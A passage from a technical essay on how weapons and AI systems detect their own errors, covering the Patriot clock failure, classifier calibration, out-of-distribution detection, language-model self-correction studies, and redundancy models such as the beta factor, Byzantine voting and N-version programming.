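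The figure also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose engineers flip 1,000 bits in the battery's computer. 600 land in unused memory and have no effect, the checks detect 300, and 100 produce a wrong output that no check detects. The tester could report coverage of 30 per cent (300 of 1,000) or 75 per cent (300 of the 400 that mattered), or say that 90 per cent of the faults did no damage (900 of 1,000). The fairest figure to compare with the crew's *d* is 75 per cent, because the crew's score also leaves out faults that never affect a track.

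A more serious problem is the choice of faults. Overall coverage is an average, weighted by how common each kind of fault is:

coverage = (share of kind 1 × coverage of kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × coverage of kind 2) + …

Suppose engineers inject 900 memory faults and detect 99 per cent of them, then inject 100 receiver faults and detect 90 per cent. They have detected 981 of 1,000 faults, so coverage is 98.1 per cent. In service, however, half of the faults are a slow drift in timing, which nobody injected and no check detects. If the other half have the same mix as the test, coverage in service is half of 98.1 per cent, or about 49 per cent. Injecting another 10,000 memory faults would make the test estimate more precise but would not reveal the drift.

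Engineers can only inject the kinds of fault they have thought of. The same team often designs the checks, so the checks are also likely to miss a fault that the test leaves out.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage it. Failing to engage an enemy missile is the opposite of shooting down a friendly aircraft, but this failure came from a wrong number inside a computer, which is the kind of error self-checks are supposed to catch. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the fault to how the system handled time.

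When the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then examined only the radar returns from a window, called the range gate, around that point. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud. If the window was in the wrong place, the computer filtered the missile out.

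The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. *Fundamentals of Computing* gives the resulting loss as about 0.000000095 for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how the error grew:

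| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate had shifted by half its width and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel (1992) points out that the rounding error alone should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time *between* two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same small proportion, the errors almost cancel, leaving an error of about a millionth of a second for pulses one second apart. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine while adapting the system to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed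 the routine in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full error remained instead of cancelling.

GAO's account does not discuss the Patriot's self-tests, but given how the fault worked, the usual ones would probably have passed. The memory was intact, so a checksum would have matched. The program was running on time, so a watchdog would not have triggered. The clock reading was plausible, and so was the position of the range gate, which was less than a kilometre from the right place. Finding the gate empty did not prove a fault either, because it would also have been empty if the first detection had not been a Scud.

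*A framework for trustworthiness assessment based on fidelity* (2015) suggests a suitable check, comparing accumulated numerical error with a safe threshold. But to include it, an engineer would first have had to realise that the error could accumulate.

People noticed the drift before the attack. The Patriot had no internal data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Army office responsible for the Patriot's software received their data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

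Army officials thought this was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their systems for so long. They still wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail, although a shift of 20 per cent in 8 hours implies 50 per cent in 20 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer every few hours would have kept the drift small, and a restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

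In the formula's terms, people detected the error two weeks early but failed to repair it in time. They had an easy way to reach a safe state but did not tell the crew when to use it. Even a timely repair might not have saved the barracks. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Faults that machines catch better than people

Machines are already better than people at catching faults with a known signature. A computer can verify the checksum of every message and restart a watchdog many times a second, all night, which no operator could do. NATO's guidance reflects this by requiring the computer, rather than a person, to control safety-related timing. Where an operator could not react quickly enough to prevent an accident, the software must put the system into a safe state and report the failure.

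Software also never skips a routine check out of boredom, so it could do some of the checklist work that served Alexander's pilots so well, and do it more consistently.

In the invented log for the battery, 40 of the 100 wrong hostile marks came from an out-of-date list of safe corridors. The crew prevented 24 of the attacks that would have followed from those marks and 16 from the other 60, for a total of 40. Software that checked the list's date and fetched the current one could match that total by preventing all 40 attacks caused by the old list, as long as the communications link was working, but it would do nothing about the other 60 wrong marks.

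### Errors in the specification

Ten of those 60 came from the rule that treats any aircraft with a silent transponder as hostile. When a friendly jet with a broken transponder approaches, the battery's receiver passes its built-in test, the program runs on time, and the jet's speed and height are plausible. These checks all pass because they compare the system's behaviour with its specification, and the error is in the specification.

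This kind of mistake is common. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* described ill-defined requirements as a recurring problem in American defence software and found that some tests relied on inaccurate models. More testing does not help if the tests are based on the same faulty requirements. NATO's guidance, for instance, calls for running a system without safety problems for 1.5 times its specified operating time. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. If they had specified eight hours, the test would have lasted 12. The range gate would have shifted by about 30 per cent, but the system would still have been able to track its target.

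Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which is checking whether it operates as intended. He argues that machines are vulnerable to deception in ways people are not, partly because they lack "a general frame of reference against which to measure faulty data". This claim is too strong if it means software can never check its inputs against anything else. A monitor with its own list of airline routes could block a shot that the transponder rule would allow, because the two are built to different specifications. But an engineer has to think of adding the routes, and the list could also be wrong.

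An operator who knows that transponders break can recognize that the rule is bad, while no check written from that rule can. But people don't always question the specification. The Army officials who received the Israeli data assumed, as the designers had, that Patriots would run for short periods, so they sent a vague warning.

Once someone has found a wrong assumption, engineers can program a machine to detect it, as they do with other known faults. A program that tells a Patriot crew to restart after eight hours would need only a few lines of code, but nobody had a reason to write it until the Israeli recordings showed that eight hours of running time mattered.

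## Checking whether learned systems know when they are wrong

In the invented log for the battery, 50 of the 100 tracks wrongly marked hostile were friendly jets that looked like attackers. The crew prevented attacks on only 10 of them, and routine self-checks would have done little better. A learned classifier can provide another warning by outputting, with each label, a number for how likely the label is to be right. The classifier can be said to "know when it is wrong" if that number tends to be lower when the label is wrong, and software can then use the number to pick out doubtful tracks.

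### Calibration

The number is the classifier's *confidence*, and a classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. To test the battery's classifier, a tester collects 1,000 tracks that it labelled with 90 per cent confidence and checks the labels against the truth. The classifier is calibrated at that level if 900 labels are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 700 are. The tester repeats this for every band of confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of tracks in each band, is the *expected calibration error*.

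The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and confident errors are penalised heavily: an answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test 15 language models, which are learned systems that generate text, on 200 questions with four possible answers each. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at that confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. One volunteer is weak evidence of how well people do in general, but some models can evidently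 match a careful person on this test, while others do much worse.

A well-calibrated classifier's confidence may not help anyone find its errors. Suppose the battery's classifier gives 99 per cent confidence to all 10,000 of its labels, of which 100 are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong labels because it is the same for every label.

A model can overestimate how often it will succeed while its confidence still helps predict which problems it will solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to resolve. They dropped 13 that proved to be already solved or badly posed. On the remaining 87, the model's average confidence was 61.7 per cent, which implies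 about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. When a problem it solved was paired at random with one it did not, the solved problem had the higher confidence about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems on which its confidence was at least 75 per cent, and 5 of the other 70.

As probabilities these numbers were dreadful, but someone with limited time could still have used them to decide where to look first.

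### Referring the least confident cases

In *selective prediction*, the system uses the ranking to act on its more confident answers and refer the rest to a person. Suppose the battery's software refers the 500 least confident of its 10,000 tracks, and those 500 contain 60 of the 100 errors. That leaves 40 errors in the other 9,500 tracks, so the error rate among the tracks that nobody reviews falls from 1 per cent to 0.42 per cent.

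Referring more tracks leaves fewer errors but takes increasing effort. The table gives invented figures for the battery, and its last column shows what happens when conditions change.

| Tracks referred | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate in the rest | Errors among them after conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.76% | 2 |
| 500 | 60 | 40 | 0.42% | 10 |
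| 2,000 | 85 | 15 | 0.19% | 30 |
| 5,000 | 96 | 4 | 0.08% | 65 |

In normal conditions, the first 100 referrals reveal one error for every four tracks. Increasing referrals from 2,000 to 5,000 reveals about one more error for every 270 additional tracks. The rule would also refer some real attackers, which the table does not count, and the battery would lose seconds on each one.

The crew must still correct the errors that the system refers to them. In the earlier log, they watched all 10,000 tracks and prevented 40 of the 100 wrong attacks. If they now look only at the 500 referred tracks, which include 60 of the wrong attacks, and are no better at judging them, they will prevent 40 per cent of the 60, or 24, which is fewer than before. To match the earlier result, they must prevent two thirds of the 60. That may be realistic, since they have twenty times as long for each track and about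 one in eight is wrong, but a tester would have to measure it.

Now suppose an allied air force arrives with a new jet whose radar return closely resembles an enemy fighter's, and the classifier labels it hostile with 97 per cent confidence. The classifier still makes 100 errors, but most are now made with high confidence. The 500 least confident tracks contain only 10 of them, compared with an average of 5 in a random 500. Even a crew that reviewed those tracks perfectly could prevent only 10 mistaken attacks, and the error rate in the unreviewed tracks would be 0.95 per cent, close to the 1 per cent rate with no referrals.

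The crew might well take this for good news. They still get 500 referrals, and far fewer of them turn out to be wrong. To discover the problem, somebody would have to check a sample of the confident tracks. In a random sample of 500 they would find about 5 errors instead of the earlier 2, a difference that could easily be luck. (The same worry applies to a system that keeps learning after certification, since its confidence may drift with no change in the world at all.)

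A referral rule like this could work with one recent model and fail badly with another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether language models could name the writer of a passage, which is very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 14.9 per cent. On the 18 per cent of answers where its confidence was at least 25 per cent, it was right 76 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right about 5 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 43 per cent. About 1 in 20 of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 per cent or more, compared with 1 in 250 for Opus 5.5.

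### Inputs unlike the training data

The new allied jet is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data on which the classifier trained. A classifier that has learned ten aircraft types will usually divide 100 per cent probability among those ten, leaving none for "none of these". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to reject any input whose highest probability falls below a set threshold. This assumes that unfamiliar objects get low probabilities, but the allied jet got 97 per cent.

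A classifier trained on the right vehicles may still receive images unlike its training data when the aircraft carrying the radar climbs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle and noted that a higher viewing angle shortens the shadows behind them, which may be enough to make the data differ in this way.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They expanded their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection "learnable" if, as the algorithm gets more training data, its error approaches the lowest its type of model could achieve, whatever unfamiliar inputs it meets from the range under study.

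They proved that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 100 friendly jets of a known type produce the same radar return as a new enemy drone, and the detector must label that return either "familiar" or "unfamiliar". If 10 drones fly, "familiar" is wrong 10 times and "unfamiliar" is wrong 100 times, so "familiar" is the better answer. If 1,000 drones fly, "unfamiliar" is better. The training data contain no drones, so they can't show how many the battery will face, and another million recordings of jets would not help.

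Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. The algorithm has to draw a boundary around the familiar inputs using only examples of those inputs, and the unfamiliar ones could lie anywhere outside it. Fang and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of neural network, detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital radar has a finite number of possible readings, but presumably far too many for a training set to cover.

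These results limit what can be guaranteed, but they do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular drone. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. A detector trained on images of jets, for example, has a decent chance of recognizing a flock of birds as unfamiliar. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, though some remain negative even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap.

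For a weapons buyer, the claim that a system "detects unfamiliar inputs" is incomplete unless the supplier specifies which kinds of input. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. If a supplier tests a detector on five unfamiliar aircraft, the results show only how it performs on those five and on aircraft that differ from the training data in similar ways.

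### Camouflage and decoys

Different objects can give similar sensor readings by chance, but an enemy can also create the similarity deliberately. An inflatable decoy with a tank's shape, a metallic coating and a heater inside is designed to make the classifier identify it as a tank with high confidence. Camouflage makes a real tank look like forest, which is common in the classifier's training data. In both cases the classifier's confidence is high, so the software does not refer the object to the crew.

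An enemy also reuses the decoys that work, and a test of language models suggests how much this kind of selection matters. In *M-GATE* (2026), models had to find grammatical errors in several languages. On ordinary sentences, they scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On sentences that linguists had picked because they were likely to fool the models, most models scored close to 0. Grammar is very different from air defence, and hard sentences are bound to produce low scores. But an enemy selects decoys in the same way, so the battery will not face a representative sample of them.

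Some deception can still be detected. The survey of out-of-distribution methods describes a method that examined activity near a neural network's output and rejected many images designed to mislead the network. Decoys also cost money, and one that matches a tank on radar may not match it on an infrared camera. Still, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists coping with unseen targets, jamming and adversarial changes among the demands on such software. A referral rate measured in peacetime is very little evidence of how well the battery would handle decoys. Someone should try to fool the classifier and report how many of the successful attempts fell among the 500 least confident tracks.

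### Language models that check their own work

Militaries are also acquiring systems that generate text. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models for writing intelligence briefings and draft reports. Palantir, an American software company, offers a platform called MetaConstellation that combines data from satellites, radars and social media. The company says users can question it in plain English. If such a system reports three rocket launchers north of a village, an analyst can ask whether it is sure. If the model then reviews its answer without any new information, researchers call the process *intrinsic self-correction*.

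The early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 200 school mathematics problems to OpenAI's GPT-4 and then asked it to review its answers. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. The older GPT-3.5 fell much further on common-sense questions, from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 after one review. Huang and colleagues thought the basic problem was that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right, so asking them to reconsider led them to change right answers as well as wrong ones.

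Those models are now several generations old. Later work has asked whether models fail to correct an error because they can't recognise it or for some other reason. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the error. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. He defined the *blind spot* as

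blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot is the percentage drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than a user's. A model that reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average across 14 models was 64.5 per cent. The models could fix these errors when they came from a user, but mostly continued past them in their own text.

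Tsui traced the blind spot to training examples, which are usually polished answers that rarely show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Training one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced it by 76 per cent.

The 64.5 per cent applies only to models that answer directly. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had a small blind spot or none, and many of the strongest current models are of this kind. Tsui also planted the errors himself. When he took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. That is a lower bound on the errors they could have caught in their own work, but it also suggests that models miss many real errors even when the errors are attributed to someone else. *Language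 Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models robustly corrected errors inserted into their own reasoning, including models without special training for long reasoning. The two findings differ partly in degree, because the effect of "Wait" also shows that models already had the ability to correct themselves.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second look removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong. On harder questions of reasoning and expert knowledge, where models had no such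 easy check, that share reached 13.25 per cent in the worst case. Averaged over all five models, self-correction still improved the results on every task, so the verdict of 2023 no longer holds as a general rule.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 29 models with openly available weights. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On reading comprehension, one large model corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. In a separate comparison of prompts, more forceful instructions to change the answer increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. An analyst who presses a model by asking "are you really sure?" may therefore make its answers less accurate.

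Zhang's accounting resembles the formula for a person who both removes errors and adds them:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

A self-check like this could make an already accurate weapon less accurate. In one of Zhang's better cases, a model repaired 20.7 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 1.4 per cent of its right ones. Its accuracy rose because it had been wrong about one time in seven, often enough for the repairs to outnumber the spoiled answers. The battery's software is wrong only 1 time in 100, so it would mark 100 of every 10,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. With the same two rates, a self-check would repair about 21 of those wrong marks but spoil about 140 of the 9,900 right ones, leaving about 220 friendly aircraft marked hostile. To break even at that rate of repair, it could spoil no more than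 about 1 right mark in 480.

A system could revise its answer only when the first response looks doubtful. Zhang tested this with a small program that used features of the first answer to decide whether to ask for a second. One model's accuracy on reading comprehension was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 per cent with revision every time and 86.0 per cent when the program chose. He calls these results exploratory. Choosing a policy for each model and task still left ten of the 82 cases worse off than with no revision.

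### Feedback from outside the model

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent when the researchers used the correct answers to tell it when to stop revising. That gain is an upper limit, since correct answers are not available in war, but weaker feedback also helps. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) collected published comparisons and found that self-correction alone had mixed and often negative effects, whereas feedback from a reliable checker or a stronger source improved on the initial results in every comparison listed.

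The same reason applies to the battery's classifier. Running the same radar return through the same software again adds no information about the aircraft, but an infrared camera, a reply from the aircraft's transponder or a flight plan from air traffic control might add some. The officers at NORAD could check their screens in a similar way in 1979, by asking the radar stations. For the 500 doubtful tracks, the software could check a second source before alerting the crew. This would help less if the second source were wrong about the same aircraft as the classifier, as may often happen with two similar models.

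Outside checks are especially useful for written intelligence, where a wrong statement can look the same as a right one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered the questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with those documents buried among others. Burying the evidence lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 to 18 percentage points. On the questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with buried evidence ranged from 38 to 71 per cent, and Sánchez warns that the models' confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

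He works for a company in this field, the test is small, and an audit found that some conclusions depended on his automatic grading. He has not yet tested defence staff work, which he names as the next setting he wants to study. But his proposed remedy would suit an intelligence report well. He suggests that each claim come with a "receipt", a pointer to the document that supports it, so that programs and analysts can check the claim without relying on the model's confidence. If a model reports three launchers north of a village, a program can check that the cited image exists and has the right date and coordinates, and an analyst can count the launchers.

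### Comparing people and models on the same errors

Testing the argument for keeping a person in the loop requires a direct comparison of how well people and models find the same errors under the same conditions. There appears to be no public comparison of this kind for weapons, and the closest studies from other fields each provide only part of what such a comparison would need.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) measured how well two older models found 145 verified errors in scientific manuscripts. They found 12.1 per cent when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when told to verify the contents. Neither model's ordinary reviews caught any of the errors in which a manuscript reversed the direction of a trend. The crew of the *Vincennes* made much the same kind of error when they called out that a climbing aircraft was descending.

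*EduPanel* (2026) instead tested whether experts could catch errors planted in some of a model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so noticing an error often led to no correction.

The figures of 22 and 55 per cent do not show that people are better than machines, because both the errors and the tasks were different. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) gave people and models the same errors, but asked how serious the errors were, so it did not test whether either group could find them. *ConfidenceBench* put the same questions to 15 models and one person, but it measured whether they knew how likely they were to be right, not whether they could find errors in someone else's answers.

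For the battery, the wrong marks that a tester planted among the crew's ordinary tracks already provide most of the material for a proper test. The tester would give the software the same tracks and let it stop any attack whose confidence fell below a threshold, chosen to give the software the same false-alarm rate as the crew. The tester could then count, for each cause of error, how many wrong attacks the crew and the software each stopped. Some of the planted tracks should imitate decoys designed by a team that has studied both the classifier and the crew, since people also make confident errors.

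## Calculating what redundancy adds

An air-defence battery can use two checkers, either two classifiers or a classifier and a person, and fire only if both mark an aircraft hostile. The benefit of adding the second checker depends mostly on how often both are wrong about the same aircraft.

Suppose each of two classifiers wrongly marks 1 friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile. If their errors are independent, an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, so the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft a year, so it would attack about one of them instead of 100.

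### Common causes and the beta factor

In practice, two classifiers often share a power supply, a radar or a list of safe flight corridors. If the list is out of date, both may mark the same friendly jet as hostile. This is a common-cause failure, and engineers often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It splits each channel's failures into two groups. A share β comes from common causes that make every channel fail at once, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then

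chance that both fail = ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the independent part is 0.009², or 0.8 in 10,000. The common-cause part is 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 in 10,000. The battery would therefore attack about 10.8 friendly aircraft a year instead of one, even though nine tenths of each classifier's errors are unrelated to the other's.

A third classifier would hardly help. If all three had to agree before the battery fired, the total would fall only from 10.8 to just over 10, because a common cause would defeat the third classifier too. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the total for two classifiers to about 2. Spending the money on a separate source of flight corridors would usually be better than buying another computer that reads the same list.

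Finding β is difficult. For pumps and valves, engineers can use years of maintenance records to count how often several failed together. A new weapon has no such records, and an enemy may create a common cause that never occurred in peacetime, such as a decoy that fools both classifiers.

### Majority votes

Requiring two classifiers to agree protects friendly aircraft but makes the battery more likely to miss attackers, since either classifier can block a shot. A *majority vote* among three classifiers can reduce both errors. If each classifier is wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is about 3 in 10,000 when *p* is 0.01.

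The table shows the expected errors per 10,000 friendly aircraft and per 10,000 attackers, assuming that each classifier gets 1 in 100 of each wrong. The last two columns apply the beta-factor model to both kinds of error.

| Battery fires if | Friendly aircraft attacked, independent errors | Attackers missed, independent errors | Friendly aircraft attacked, β = 0.1 | Attackers missed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
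| Its only classifier says "hostile" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both of two say "hostile" | 1 | 199 | 11 | 189 |
| Either of two says "hostile" | 199 | 1 | 189 | 11 |
| At least two of three say "hostile" | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Counting votes in groups can also make a wrong result more likely. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine AI workers who vote directly with nine who vote in groups of three, each group passing on only its majority verdict. If each worker is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, the paper's formulas give a wrong result about 9 times in 10,000 for the direct vote and 23 times for the groups. A commander who hears that two of three teams say "hostile" doesn't know whether six operators agreed or only four.

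### Byzantine faults

Voting also assumes that each component sends the same vote to every recipient. A component that sends different votes to different recipients has a *Byzantine fault*. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who imagined Byzantine generals trying to agree on a plan while traitors among them sent conflicting messages. The same problem can arise without malice. If a worn transmitter sends a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, one computer may read it as 0 and another as 1.

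Suppose computers A, B and C each control a launcher. A classifies a track as hostile and B classifies it as friendly. C is faulty, and sends "hostile" to A and "friendly" to B. A now counts two votes for hostile, while B counts two for friendly, so two working computers act on opposite majorities. Exchanging the votes they received doesn't resolve the conflict, because if A reports to B that C voted "hostile", B can't tell whether C sent conflicting votes or A is misreporting what it received.

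A fourth computer, D, solves this problem. A, B and D each tell the others what C told them, and all three record the most common version. They end up with the same list of votes, so they reach the same decision. In general, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 components to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, so tolerating two requires seven.

The rule ensures that the healthy computers agree, but not that they are right. It also assumes that no more than *f* components are faulty at once. If all four computers run the same defective classifier, they can all agree that a friendly jet is hostile.

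### How Ariane 5 lost both guidance units

Identical copies protect well against parts wearing out, because two receivers rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this doesn't automatically hold for software, whose faults come from its design.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software lacked a range check and had been written for the earlier Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the velocity figure grew too large for the software to convert. The standby unit shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, and the active unit failed in the same way a fraction of a second later.

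A calculation that served no purpose after lift-off had left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The official inquiry found that the designers had planned for random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense for such failures, because the other is probably healthy. For this software fault, β was effectively 1, so both units shut down and left the rocket without guidance.

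Two copies of the same software don't always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran identical software on two loosely connected machines. These systems survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appear only in particular internal states and the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. Running two copies in different states might also have exposed the Patriot's clock error. A program comparing a computer that had run for 100 hours with one restarted eight hours earlier would have found their range gates more than 600 metres apart.

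### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

*N-version programming* is meant to avoid shared design faults by having N separate teams write a program to the same specification and letting the programs vote. Its advocates in the 1970s and 1980s generally assumed that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a direct test of that assumption.

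Their task was a simplified anti-missile system from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size), and decide whether to allow an interceptor to launch. The researchers had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote one program. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions only by email. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them.

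The researchers next ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 outputs, including intermediate results, was wrong. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

The 27 programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases, slightly less than 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened about 127 times. On two cases, eight programs failed.

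Some students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had misunderstood the geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not find the cause in the specification. Shared training at one university doesn't explain the result either, since the common faults they examined all involved programs from both universities.

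About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. The researchers suggested that this happened because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

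The experiment's data don't support rejecting the use of several versions, although many people took the experiment as a reason to do so. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when the researchers formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single programs. Voting usually helped, but nobody could calculate by how much from the reliability of the individual programs.

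### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independently written programs can fail on the same input. Of all the programs that people might write to a given specification, let θ be the share that get a particular input wrong. Later writers call θ the *difficulty* of that input.

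For one particular input, two programs chosen at random are both wrong with probability θ². Across all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance of joint failure is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. A standard identity splits this into two parts:

joint failure = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])², the average failure rate squared, is the rate of joint failure we would expect if failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence. The actual and expected rates are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

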